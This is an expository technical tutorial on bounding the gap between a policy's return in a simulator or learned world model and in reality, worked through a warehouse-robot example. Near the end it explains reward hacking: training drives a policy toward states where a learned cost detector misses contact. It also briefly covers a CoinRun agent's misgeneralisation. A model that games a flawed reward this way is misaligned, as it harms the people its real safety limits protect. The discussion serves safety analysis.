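# Validating a learned environment model and bounding the reward gap between training and deployment

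## What has to be shown before a simulated result supports a safety claim

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions. The program tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to raise the total. Much of this training happens in an environment model, which may be a simulator written by hand or a neural network that learned from recorded data to predict what happens next (a world model). The trained program is then used in a real warehouse, vehicle or computer system, which never behaves exactly as the model did.

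Validating the model means using evidence from the real environment to find out how far the model's results hold there. Suppose a robot stays within a collision limit in the simulator. To support the claim that it will also stay within the limit in the warehouse, validation has to establish how closely the simulator must match the warehouse to justify that conclusion.

### Why train in a model at all

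*Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) points out that a program learning by trial and error in the real environment must visit harmful states in order to learn to avoid them. Some errors are too dangerous to make there. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but should never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. In a model, the robot can make that mistake without causing harm.

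Simulation also saves time and money. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained control policies in simulation for as many as 200 million steps in under an hour on one consumer graphics card. A physical robot making fifty decisions a second would have to run non-stop for about 46 days to collect the same experience, and it would suffer wear and falls. Policies for two of the paper's tasks were then deployed on real hardware, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1.

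The same reasons apply to software. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model acts through tools such as e-mail, databases or payment services. If it deletes the wrong files in a customer's account, the files are gone, so developers first try such agents out on stand-ins for the real tools. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes one such test environment, ToolEmu, which has emulated tools and 144 multi-step tasks. A second language model scores each attempt for safety and helpfulness.

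### States, policies and returns

For a wheeled robot that carries boxes through a warehouse, the *state* s is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where the robot is, how fast it moves, and where the people and shelves are. An *action* a is a command to the motors. The *transition function* P(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The *reward* r(s, a) is the score for that step. A *policy* π is the rule that picks the action, possibly at random, and π(a | s) is the probability that it picks a in state s. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (Da, Turnau and colleagues, 2025) presents these pieces in the usual way, as a Markov decision process, with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

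The *return* of one episode is the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

and J(π) is its expected value, an average over starting states and over everything that happens by chance afterwards. Safety limits usually concern a second score, the cost c, which sums in the same way to a *cost return* with expected value J_C(π). Keeping the two apart stops a policy from buying its way out of collisions with fast deliveries.

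The warehouse robot incurs a cost of 1 for every step in which it touches a person or a shelf, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, a robot in permanent contact would have a cost return of 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the cost return lies between 0 and 100. The operator sets a limit of 5. In the simulator, the policy has an expected cost return of 4.

What does a 5 mean physically? The *visitation distribution* gives the answer. It records how often a policy reaches each state and action, with later steps discounted:

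d^π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1. Some papers omit it, so their formulas differ by that factor. The expected cost return is the average cost under this distribution, divided by 1 − γ. For the robot, this is 100 times the discounted share of steps spent in contact. The limit of 5 therefore allows contact for 5% of discounted time, and the simulated policy is in contact for 4%.

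This is weaker than it may sound, because the limit applies to an average. A robot that ran flawlessly in nineteen episodes out of twenty and stayed pressed against somebody throughout the twentieth would meet it exactly. Discounting also gives late harm little weight. A robot that touched nothing for 300 steps and then stayed in contact forever would have a cost return of about 4.9. Both problems come from the choice of cost and limit, so validating the model will not fix them.

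Now write M for the real environment and M̂ for the environment model. A hat marks whatever belongs to the model, so Ĵ(π) is the expected return of π in M̂. The *reward gap* of the policy is

J(π) − Ĵ(π),

with the same policy on both sides. Da and colleagues subtract the other way round, simulator minus reality, which changes only the sign. With costs in place of rewards the gap is J_C(π) − Ĵ_C(π), and a positive value is the dangerous one, because the policy then does more harm in reality than in the model. The two gaps can differ widely. A simulator may predict deliveries per hour almost perfectly and still be poor on collisions, so evidence about the first says little about the second.

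### Where the model and reality can differ

Plaut argues that many safety failures in deployment come from differences between the training environment and the real one, because a developer would be unlikely to release a system that had misbehaved in training. He grants some exceptions, such as a failure that occurred in training but too rarely for anyone to notice. Such a failure is already part of Ĵ_C(π), and running the simulator long enough would reveal it, so it does not contribute to the gap. The gap comes from real differences between M and M̂, which can enter in four places.

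**Transitions** differ when the same action in the same state leads to a different next state in simulation than in deployment. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the simulated robot stops short of a shelf that the real robot hits. For a software agent, the transition is a tool's response. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, note that agents often train where every call succeeds immediately, while real services time out or return incomplete responses. Like Da and colleagues, they list actions as a separate source of difference, to cover motor delay and imprecise execution. But these also change which state follows a command, so they can be counted as transition differences without loss.

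**Starting states or tasks** may differ between training and deployment even when the rules are identical. Plaut describes a case from CoinRun, a simple platform video game. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When the experimenters moved the coin to a random place, the agent went past it to the right-hand wall, still skillfully jumping gaps and avoiding enemies. The game's physics had not changed. The equivalent in the warehouse would be a shift that begins with pallets standing in the aisles, when every simulated shift began with clear aisles.

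**Observations.** A policy acts on what it observes, which may be less than the full state. Simulators often provide the complete, exact state, as Da and colleagues remark, whereas real sensors are noisy and miss things, such as a person behind a shelf. Liu and colleagues report a software version of this problem from an earlier study of tool-calling in several languages. When users wrote in Chinese instead of English, the error rate of GPT-5, a model from August 2025, rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and that of Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models typically interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in its fields in Chinese where the interface accepted only English, an error that a test set written in English would have missed.

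The **reward function** may give the same state and action a different score in simulation than in deployment. The simulator might count a contact only when two solid outlines overlap, and so miss a box that sticks out from a shelf. Liu and colleagues cite tests that score an agent on accuracy but leave out the delay and fees its tool calls incur in real use. When a robot scores worse because it skidded, the scoring rule is the same and the error is in the simulator's transitions.

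A published guarantee may cover only some of these differences, so it is worth checking which. The analysis by As and colleagues lets only the transitions differ. The analysis by Tangri and Calliess also lets the starting states differ, but assumes that costs and rewards follow the same rule in both environments. Such results can be extended to sensors by treating the sensor reading as part of the state, so that a worse camera becomes a difference in transitions. That difference must also be measured, because a bound computed from wheel and floor data alone will not include it.

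### The margin argument

The step from simulator to safety claim is short. Let ℓ be the limit and ε a number of at least zero. If

Ĵ_C(π) ≤ ℓ − ε  and  J_C(π) − Ĵ_C(π) ≤ ε,

then adding the two lines gives J_C(π) ≤ ℓ. The real cost is within the limit.

For the warehouse robot, ℓ is 5 and the simulated cost is 4, so the margin is 1. We therefore have to show that this policy's cost gap is at most 1, or one percentage point of discounted time in contact. Only underestimated collisions matter, because the conclusion still holds if the simulator exaggerates them. Without evidence about the simulator, the real cost return could be as high as 100 and the gap as high as 96, so validation has to lower the bound on the gap from 96 to at most 1.

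If the best available bound on the gap is 3, the real cost is at most 7, which proves neither that the robot is safe nor that it is unsafe. The engineers can look for a tighter bound, or they can train the robot to a stricter limit in the simulator, say 2, which widens the margin between the real and simulated limits to 3. Tangri and Calliess call this the simulation margin. They prove that the real limit minus the real cost is at least the simulation margin minus the bound on the gap, less a correction for cutting episodes off at a finite length. But each policy has its own gap, and retraining produces a new policy. A more cautious robot may keep to wide aisles where the simulator is accurate, or it may detour through a part of the building that nobody measured.

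As and colleagues prove an inequality of the same form, in which the real cost is at most the simulated cost plus a term that grows with the mismatch in transitions. They also tested on hardware what happens without a margin. They trained policies by domain randomisation, which uses many variants of the simulator with different physical settings in the hope that reality resembles one of them. On both a race car and a Unitree Go1, these policies met the cost limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin in reality. Policies stayed within the limit on both machines when an extra cost was added in training wherever the variants' predictions of the next state differed. Each policy had five trials on the car and ten on the Go1, which is enough to reveal a large violation but is weak evidence that a policy that passed would keep passing.

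The simulated 4 is an average over a finite number of simulated episodes, so it has some sampling error. Ariq and Ahmad (2026), in *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right*, argue that the final bound must include this error, although it is easy to run enough simulated episodes to make it negligible. The example treats the 4 as exact. ε is harder to obtain because it depends on the real environment.

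### One policy, every policy, or only the order

People mean different things when they call a simulator "accurate enough", and only some of those meanings support the margin argument.

The weakest useful claim is that the gap for a single policy π, fixed in advance, is at most ε. The standard tool for proving it is the simulation lemma, which turns errors in predicted transitions and rewards into a bound on the gap. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes the lemma as comparing the value of a single policy under two environments. This bound is all the margin argument needs for a warehouse robot whose policy nobody will change, but it no longer applies if the policy is updated.

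A stronger claim is that |J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ ε for every policy π in some class Π at once. A developer needs this, or something close to it, when validating the simulator before training, because nobody yet knows which policy the training will produce. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, make it the aim of building a simulator. They prefer it to the more demanding ideal of a model whose entire behavior is indistinguishable from reality. Their example is a television showing static in the background. A model that leaves out the static is a bad copy of the room, but it still gives every policy the right value, provided the static affects neither the rewards nor anything the robot does. The match holds only for the rewards in question, so if the operator later adds a penalty for noise, the old evidence does not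 carry over. Dann and colleagues also warn against their weakest criterion, which requires only that the *best achievable* return be the same in both environments, because entirely different policies can achieve that return in each.

A bound over a class also limits how much performance is lost by training in the model. Let π* be the best policy in reality and π̂ the best in the model. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

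The first and last brackets are each at most ε, and the middle one cannot be positive because π̂ is the best policy in the model. The loss is therefore at most 2ε, twice the error bound for a single policy, as *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) also notes. The ε bound has to hold for both π̂ and π*, and π* is unknown, which is another reason to want a bound over the whole policy class.

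The last claim is that the model correctly predicts which of two policies is better. This can be true even if its predicted returns are far off. If the model understates every policy's return by the same amount, the error cancels in each comparison. Ariq and Ahmad tested 45 policies on each of two simulated movement tasks, using a physics simulator to stand in for reality and a learned model to stand in for the simulator. On walker-walk, the highest true return was 171.0 and the highest predicted return was 136.5. The two rankings still agreed well, with a Kendall correlation of 0.80, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. On the other task, the correlation was 0.96.

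Developers often want a simulator only to rank policies, and some benchmarks claim to do only that. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), which tests robot policies in reconstructions of real scenes, counts a comparison as correct when the simulator and the real trials favor the same one of two policies. It explicitly makes no claim about absolute success rates. A correct ranking is not enough to support a safety limit. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) similarly says that choosing among candidates requires only relative values, while judging the cost and danger of a deployment may require an absolute value.

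Suppose the warehouse simulator gives policy A a cost return of 4 and policy B a cost return of 6, while the real values are 9 and 11. The simulator ranks the policies correctly, but both exceed the limit in reality. A simulator can also predict both returns to within 1 and still rank the policies wrongly. If A scores 4.0 in the simulator and 4.9 in reality, and B scores 4.5 and 3.6, both policies are safe, but the simulator ranks A as better when its real cost return is higher.

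## How errors in predicted transitions add up to a reward gap

The warehouse operator has to show that one policy's cost gap is at most 1. Measuring that gap directly requires running the policy in the warehouse, but engineers can test single moves. They put the robot in some state, send a command, and see whether it ends up where the simulator predicted. The simulation lemma uses the errors they find to bound the gap. Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the lemma in 2002, in work on efficient exploration, and it now exists in many forms. For now, we assume that only the transitions differ between the simulator and the warehouse. Errors in the scoring rule add a separate term, which grows more slowly with the length of the task.

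### Swapping the model for reality one step at a time

Let V̂(s) be the *continuation cost* of state s, which is the expected discounted cost the policy collects if it starts in s and runs in the simulator from then on. Like the cost return, V̂(s) lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for the robot.

The gap can be broken down using a series of mixed episodes, in which the robot makes its first k moves on the real floor and the simulator takes over from wherever the robot ends up. When k is 0, every move is simulated and the expected cost is Ĵ_C(π), or 4. As k grows, the expected cost approaches J_C(π), so the gap is the sum of the changes in expected cost from replacing each simulated move with a real one.

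Take the swap of the move at step t. Up to that move both episodes run on the real floor, so they reach each state and action with the same probability. After it, both run in the simulator. The only difference is whether the next state s′ comes from the real distribution P or the predicted distribution P̂. The swap therefore changes the expected cost by

γᵗ⁺¹ × the average of ( E_P[V̂(s′)] − E_P̂[V̂(s′)] ),

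where the average runs over the states and actions that the policy really reaches at step t. Adding up all the swaps collects these averages into the visitation distribution d^π of the real environment:

J_C(π) − Ĵ_C(π) = γ/(1 − γ) × the average over d^π of ( E_P[V̂(s′)] − E_P̂[V̂(s′)] ).

This equation is exact, however inaccurate the simulator is. The lecture slides *Model-based RL under the Generative Model Setting* prove it in the same way, by adding and subtracting the cost of one real step followed by simulated steps.

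To get a bound, we need to limit the expression in brackets. The *total variation distance* between P and P̂ is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. If it is 0.01, then shifting 1% of the probability from some next states to others turns one distribution into the other. No such shift can change the continuation cost by more than 100, so the average changes by at most 1. In general the bracket is at most the distance divided by 1 − γ. With ε for the average distance over d^π, the result is

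|J_C(π) − Ĵ_C(π)| ≤ γε/(1 − γ)².

Fan and Ramadge (2020) derive the same formula in a different way in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. Some versions of the formula measure the error by the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences in probability and is twice the total variation distance. It helps to check which distance a paper uses before putting in numbers.

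The formula contains 1/(1 − γ) twice. One factor is the number of steps at which the simulator can go wrong, about 100 for the robot. The other is the most that a single wrong step can change the cost return, also 100. If the simulator's average one-step error ε is 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99, which is not useful because no cost return can exceed 100. To bring the bound down to the margin of 1, ε has to be about 0.0001, roughly one badly wrong prediction in ten thousand moves. A longer horizon requires a smaller ε. With γ = 0.999, the same margin of one percentage point of contact time needs an ε of about 0.00001.

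Differences in starting states are less damaging because they enter only once. If the real and simulated distributions of starting states differ by a total variation distance of ε₀, this adds at most ε₀/(1 − γ) to the bound. Suppose one real shift in a hundred begins with pallets in the aisles, and no simulated shift does. Then ε₀ is 0.01 and the extra term is 1, which equals the whole margin even if the simulated physics is perfect.

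*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the squared factor as the reason some methods run the model for fewer than ten steps at a time. Fan and Ramadge analyse this practice, in which short simulated runs branch off from states that the real system has visited. If the short runs have a discount factor of 0.9 inside a task with γ = 0.99, the number multiplying ε falls from 9,900 to 900. But their bound also contains a term that comes to 10 here and remains even if the model is perfect, because short runs do not visit states in the same proportions as long ones. That term may be acceptable when training a policy, but it makes the bound too loose to show that the reward gap is within an operator's margin of 1.

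### A tighter bound, and when it helps

The bound of 99 looks suspiciously large, and if the error is at most 0.01 in *every* state, it is. Picture a real robot and a simulated robot that start in the same state. As long as they are together, we can match up their random outcomes so that they stay together with probability at least 1 − ε at each step. This pairing is called a *coupling*. After t steps they are still together with probability at least (1 − ε)ᵗ, and until they part they collect the same costs. After that, their costs differ by at most 1 per step. The gap is therefore at most

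Σₜ γᵗ × (1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ) = 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) = γε / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε))).

At ε = 0.01 this gives 49.7. In *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, Sam Lobel and Ronald Parr prove the same bound by tracking how much the two distributions over states still overlap. Their ε is an L1 distance, so it must be halved for the two formulas to match. They attribute the looseness of the older proof to a kind of double counting. That proof adds a new error at every step, as if robots that had already parted could part again, so over a long horizon the errors add up to more than 100% of the probability.

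They also construct a case that meets the new bound exactly, which shows that the bound cannot be improved. In a warehouse version of this case, the real robot is permanently stuck against a shelf, while the simulated robot has a 1% chance of coming free at each step. The real cost return is 100 and the simulated one is 50.25.

| One-step error ε in every state | Older bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
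| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The tight bound makes a large difference only where both bounds are too big to be useful. When ε is far below 1 − γ, the robots will probably stay together for the whole effective length of the task, so there is little double counting to remove. For a margin of 1, the tight bound raises the permitted error only from 0.000101 to 0.000102.

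The condition "in every state" also matters. Suppose the simulator is wrong only about the first move. The real robot gets wedged against a shelf on that move and stays there, while the simulated robot drives off and never touches anything. The one-step error is 1 at the start and 0 afterwards. The first step has weight 0.01 in the visitation distribution, so the average error is 0.01, but the reward gap is 99. The older bound is therefore exact for an average error, and 49.7 would be too low. Real test data mostly yield averages, so an engineer will usually have to use the older bound.

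### Whose visits the average covers

The derivation above averages over the states that the policy under test reaches in the real warehouse. The swaps also work in the opposite order, starting from an entirely real episode and replacing its early moves with simulated ones. The average is then over the states the policy reaches in simulation, and the continuation cost is the real one. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Modhe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) states the lemma in this form.

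Each version has a practical drawback. One uses states visited in simulation, which are easy to generate, but somebody still has to put the real robot into those states to see what happens next, and the real continuation cost is unknown. The other uses the simulator's continuation cost, which is easy to compute, but it requires states from real runs of a policy that nobody has yet cleared for use.

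So the data usually come from something else, such as an older controller or a human driver. Write d^D for how often each state and action occurs in those data, and ε_D for the average error there. The *coverage ratio* is

C = the largest value of d^π(s, a)/d^D(s, a) over all states and actions.

The new policy visits each state-action pair at most C times as often as it appears in the data. The model's average error under that policy is therefore at most C × ε_D, where ε_D is its average error on the data, and the reward gap is at most Cγε_D/(1 − γ)².

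Suppose the simulator is accurate everywhere except in narrow aisles, where its one-step error is 0.1. The old controller spent 0.1% of its time in those aisles, so the average error over its logs is 0.0001 and the bound is 0.99, just inside the margin. A new policy takes shortcuts through the aisles and visits every state and action there fifty times as often. Under this policy, the simulator's average error is 0.005 and the bound is 49.5, even though the simulator has not changed. If the old controller had never entered the aisles, C would be infinite, and the logs would give no bound on the new policy's gap. C also depends on where the new policy goes in the real warehouse, and estimating that with the simulator means relying on the same model that is being tested.

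Another way to handle a change of policy is to compare the two policies' actions in the same states. Fan and Ramadge show that replacing one policy with another changes the expected return by at most δ/(1 − γ)², where δ is the average total variation distance between their choices of action. The bound on the reward gap includes two such terms because the policy is replaced both in reality and in the model. At γ = 0.99, an average distance of just 0.01 makes each term 100. The bound stays finite when the coverage ratio is infinite, but it is useful only if the policies are almost identical.

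The same question of whose visits count comes up again for a policy that training has picked because it does best in the model. As before, its loss is at most the sum of its own gap and that of the best real policy. With rewards between 0 and 1, the lemma turns this into

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ γ/(1 − γ)² × (ε_π* + ε_π̂),

where each ε is an average over that policy's own real visits. With errors of 0.0001 on both, the loss is at most 1.98. Driving π̂ around the warehouse can reveal ε_π̂, but π* may go to places where π̂ never does, and there the simulator may be wrong in a way that made a good route look bad. For a safety claim this does not matter, because a better policy left undiscovered harms nobody.

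### When a near miss counts as a total error

When a model predicts a single outcome, total variation distance does not measure how far off the prediction is. Suppose the real robot always stops 1.000 metres from a shelf and the simulator predicts 1.001 metres. The event "the robot is exactly 1.000 metres away" has probability 1 in reality and 0 in the simulator, so the distance is 1, the maximum. It would also be 1 if the prediction were off by ten metres, or if a video model that outputs one image got the shade of one pixel slightly wrong. Fan and Ramadge raise this problem for deterministic simulators, and *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data* (2026) addresses it for policies that choose among learned codes for actions. Both instead measure how far apart the outcomes are.

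The *Wasserstein distance* does this. It is the smallest average distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other, and for the two stopping points it is one millimetre. To convert millimetres into cost, we need the continuation cost to be *Lipschitz*, which means that moving the robot by a distance x never changes V̂ by more than L × x, for some constant L. The exact equation then gives

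|J_C(π) − Ĵ_C(π)| ≤ γ/(1 − γ) × L × w,

where w is the average Wasserstein distance over d^π. If L is 10 per metre and the simulator is off by a millimetre on average, the bound is 99 × 10 × 0.001 = 0.99. The same simulator had a total variation error of 1.

For the robot as described, there may be no finite L, let alone one as small as 10, because the cost is 1 for a contact and 0 for a near miss, and less than a millimetre can separate them. Fan and Ramadge distrust the assumption in general for a similar reason, since a small push to a walking robot's leg can decide whether it falls. One remedy is a graded cost that rises from 0 to 1 as the robot comes within ten centimetres of an obstacle. The graded cost is never lower than the contact cost, so a limit on it also limits contact. The simulated figure of 4 has to be recomputed with the graded cost and will go up.

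The graded cost changes by 10 per metre in a single step. Over a whole episode, the lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) give the standard result that L is at most 10/(1 − γκ), where κ is the factor by which the distance between two nearby simulated robots can grow in one step. If κ is 1, and small differences neither grow nor shrink, L can be as large as 1,000 per metre. A one-millimetre error then gives a bound of 99 again, and a margin of 1 requires predictions accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) finds the same pattern for networks that predict in a compressed space. When κ is 1 and there is no discounting, a small one-step error makes the error in the return grow with the square of the number of steps.

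The outcome depends heavily on κ. If the robot's steering keeps pulling it back to the middle of its lane, so that κ is 0.9, L falls to about 92 per metre and the bound for a millimetre of error falls to 9.1. If κ exceeds 1/γ, about 1.01 here, the formula for L no longer applies. Fan and Ramadge prove a weaker result for some systems of this kind. Applied to costs, it limits how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one, which is the direction a safety claim needs. But the error appears under a square root, and with the graded cost, one term alone would require an average prediction error of about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, roughly the width of an atom.

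### Counting only the errors that change the cost

All these bounds start from the exact equation and replace the expression in brackets with something larger. *Value-aware* methods keep that expression and measure how much the simulator's error about the next state changes the continuation cost. Ariq and Ahmad build their analysis on this quantity, which they call the model residual. Modhe and colleagues explain it with two different states that have the same value. Standard training penalises a model for predicting one instead of the other, but a value-aware measure counts no error because the policy does equally well from both.

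Suppose the robot's simulator gets the next state wrong in 1% of moves, as before, but the mistakes mostly concern which side of an empty aisle the robot is on. The predicted and actual continuation costs then differ by 0.5 on average when there is a mistake, so the gap is at most 99 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.495. This is within the margin, whereas the original argument gave a bound of 99 for the same error rate, which was too large to be useful. Even a rough limit on how much V̂ varies helps. If V̂ never varies by more than 30 across the relevant states, then 30 can replace 100 in the original argument, and the bound drops from 99 to 29.7.

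Weighting the simulator's errors by its own values, V̂, is not circular if the states come from real runs, because the exact equation uses V̂ and holds even where V̂ is badly wrong about reality. *Model approximation* also finds a small advantage in using the simulator's values. Its bound on the loss from training in the model contains one factor of 1/(1 − γ) if the errors are weighted by the simulator's optimal values, and two if they are weighted by the real optimal values.

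The evidence becomes narrower, however, because V̂ belongs to one policy and one cost function, and a change in either means weighing all the errors again. *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) studies what is needed to cover many policies at once. If the simulator's one-step effect on the expected return is wrong by at most 0.01 for every policy, when applied to that policy's own value function, then every policy's return is wrong by at most 0.01/(1 − γ) = 1. Since values can range up to 100, this is a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, the same ratio as before. In the worst case, then, errors still add up over long horizons under value-aware measures, but these measures help because most errors are not the worst case. Grimm and colleagues also found that a model with limited capacity sometimes led to better decisions when it was accurate for a few value functions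 than when it was less accurate for many.

A learned value function can also go out of date. Modhe and colleagues found that value-aware training performed poorly when the value network lagged behind the changing model. Refitting the network during model training largely solved this, and the method then came close to standard training on most of their simulated robot tasks and beat it on some. A stale V̂ would be more serious in a safety argument, because the exact equation holds only for the continuation cost of the current policy in the current simulator.

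### DeepSPI: limiting how far the policy may move

Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, combine several of these ideas for a policy and a world model that learn together. An encoder compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, the world model predicts how that list will change, and the policy acts on it. Their theorem concerns a new policy, when all the data come from the old one. It says that the return gap is at most

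T × (ℓ_R/γ + K × ℓ_P) / (1/D − γ).

Here T is the average length of an episode under the old policy. ℓ_R is the average error in predicted rewards on the old policy's data, and ℓ_P is the average error in predicted transitions on the same data, measured by Wasserstein distance. K takes the place of the Lipschitz constant L. D is the largest factor by which the new policy raises the probability of any action in any state.

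D serves as a coverage ratio. A sequence of t + 1 decisions is at most Dᵗ⁺¹ times as likely under the new policy as under the old one. Multiplying this bound by the discount γᵗ and summing over all t gives 1/(1/D − γ), the factor in the theorem. The sum is finite only if D is below 1/γ. D depends only on the two policies, so a developer can compute it without knowing which states the new policy will visit in the real environment.

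The theorem's assumptions are demanding, however. Episodes must eventually end, γ must exceed 1/2, and nearby compressed states must not move apart by a factor of 1/γ or more in one step. With γ = 0.99, D must stay below about 1.0101, so an action that the old policy chose half the time can rise to at most about 50.5%. The theorem also requires a very small transition error. If episodes last 1,000 steps, rewards are at most 1 and predicted perfectly, the world model has discrete states, and D is 1.005, the average transition error must be about 0.000000025 to guarantee a gap of at most 1. That is roughly 4,000 times stricter than the simulation lemma's requirement for an unchanged policy.

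The algorithm, DeepSPI, follows the theory loosely. It builds on PPO, a standard training method that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion in one update. DeepSPI subtracts the world model's prediction errors from the quantity that PPO maximises, so that PPO's restraint also applies to changes in the encoder. This discourages large changes without forbidding them, and Delgrange and colleagues acknowledge that a strict limit is much harder to enforce. PPO users commonly set the proportion at 10% or 20%, but even a 10% increase would satisfy the theorem only for γ below about 0.91.

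Delgrange and colleagues tested DeepSPI on 57 Atari games. They made the games less predictable by repeating the previous action with probability 0.3 and starting each game after a random delay. In aggregate, DeepSPI scored higher than PPO and DeepMDP, an earlier method that trains on the same prediction errors but does not constrain the encoder. DeepSPI also had lower transition errors during training. These results are encouraging for the training method, but they do not measure the return gap that the theorem bounds.

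In those runs, the policy learned from the real game, with the world model as an aid. A variant, DreamSPI, trained the policy on imagined games inside the world model, the situation the gap bound is meant for. It made progress in several games, but its median score was lower than that of both PPO and DeepMDP. Delgrange and colleagues had expected this because their world model learns only from fresh data, while most methods of this kind reuse old experience.

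## When the training reward differs from the real one

For every bound so far, we assumed that the simulator and the warehouse score each step in the same way. Here we consider a simulated robot that moves exactly like the real one but is trained on a different score from the one the operator cares about. This happens easily when the score is learned. The warehouse engineers cannot write a rule for every way a box might stick out of a shelf, so they train a neural network to recognise contact from camera images that people have labelled. We write c(s, a) for the true cost and ĉ(s, a) for the network's estimate.

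Both robots visit the same states equally often, so the gap is the average scoring error, added up over the episode:

J_C(π) − Ĵ_C(π) = 1/(1 − γ) × the average over d^π of ( c(s, a) − ĉ(s, a) ).

If the network is never wrong by more than ε_r in any state, the gap is at most ε_r/(1 − γ). Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) prove this bound in *STARC* as a first step towards comparing reward functions. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears only once because a wrong score does not change where the robot goes, so it causes no further error on later steps. For the warehouse robot, a margin of 1 allows a scoring error of 0.01 per step, a hundred times the permitted transition error.

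When both kinds of error are present, their terms add:

|J_C(π) − Ĵ_C(π)| ≤ ε_r/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)².

An engineer could split the margin equally between the two errors, which permits a scoring error of 0.005 and a transition error of about 0.00005. The tight bound in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* also covers both errors, provided they hold in every state. With ε and ε_r both at 0.01, the bound is 50.3, compared with 49.7 for the transition error alone. The scoring error adds only about 0.5 because the bound already includes the largest possible difference in cost once the real and simulated robots diverge.

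*On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) bounds the reward gap by a similar sum for systems without randomness, measuring transition error as a distance. The bound held in all 525 simulated cases, but the median bound was about 65 times the actual gap. Dividing the bound by 65 to estimate the gap would be unsafe, because in the worst cases the gap came within about 0.1% of the bound. The analysis also suggests that if transition error and reward error shrink at the same rate as each other with more data, a data budget is best split between transitions and reward labels in proportion to what each error still contributes to the bound.

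If labellers' ratings scatter evenly around the true value, the scatter averages out of the equation above, but a systematic error does not. Timor and colleagues show that evenly scattered noise also leaves the updates of REINFORCE, a standard training method, correct on average.

### A small average error is not enough

A contact detector that answers yes or no has an error of either 0 or 1 on each image, so a uniform error bound of 0.01 would require it never to be wrong. In practice, engineers measure its average error on test images, which depends on the images they choose.

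Suppose the detector fails to notice contact with pallets wrapped in clear film. These cases make up 0.01% of the test images, and the detector is right on all the others, so its average error is 0.0001, which looks a hundred times better than necessary. Training then produces a policy that spends half its discounted time sliding along wrapped pallets to keep itself straight. The average error under this policy is 0.5 per step, and the gap is 50. If the policy's simulated cost is 4, its real cost is 54, even though the simulated physics is perfect. In terms of the coverage ratio from the previous section, the bad states are 5,000 times as frequent under the policy as in the test data.

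Training makes this outcome more likely than it would be by chance. Contact with a bare shelf carries a penalty and contact with film does not, so if leaning on something speeds up deliveries, training favours leaning on film. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing what its designers wanted, as a change of distribution of this kind. Optimisation moves the policy towards cases that the reward's training data hardly covered.

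*Regret* is the loss from training on the wrong reward, measured as the true return of the best policy minus that of the chosen policy. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, a paper listed in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, argues that low training error does not guarantee low regret. For a given data distribution, a low enough error can guarantee low regret, but if the error is fixed first, some data distributions still allow high regret.

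Suppose the data distribution is fixed in advance and gives every state-action pair probability at least m. An average error of ε_D then limits the error in any single pair to ε_D/m, since a larger error would push the average above ε_D. A low enough average error therefore bounds the gap for every policy, and bounds the regret at twice that amount. But the required average error may be too small to achieve. With a million state-action pairs, m is at most one in a million, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 requires an average error of at most 0.00000001.

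For any positive average error the developer is willing to accept, the badly scored states can be rare enough in the test data for the average to stay within that limit. If some policy can stay in those states, its reward gap can still be close to 100, so no threshold on test error is safe without information about coverage.

A low error can also suffice if something stops the policy from moving far from the data. Developers of language models often subtract from the reward a penalty of β times the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from a reference model's. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r̂/β), where r̂ is the learned reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that the relevant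 error is therefore exponentially weighted and differs from the ordinary average error on reference data.

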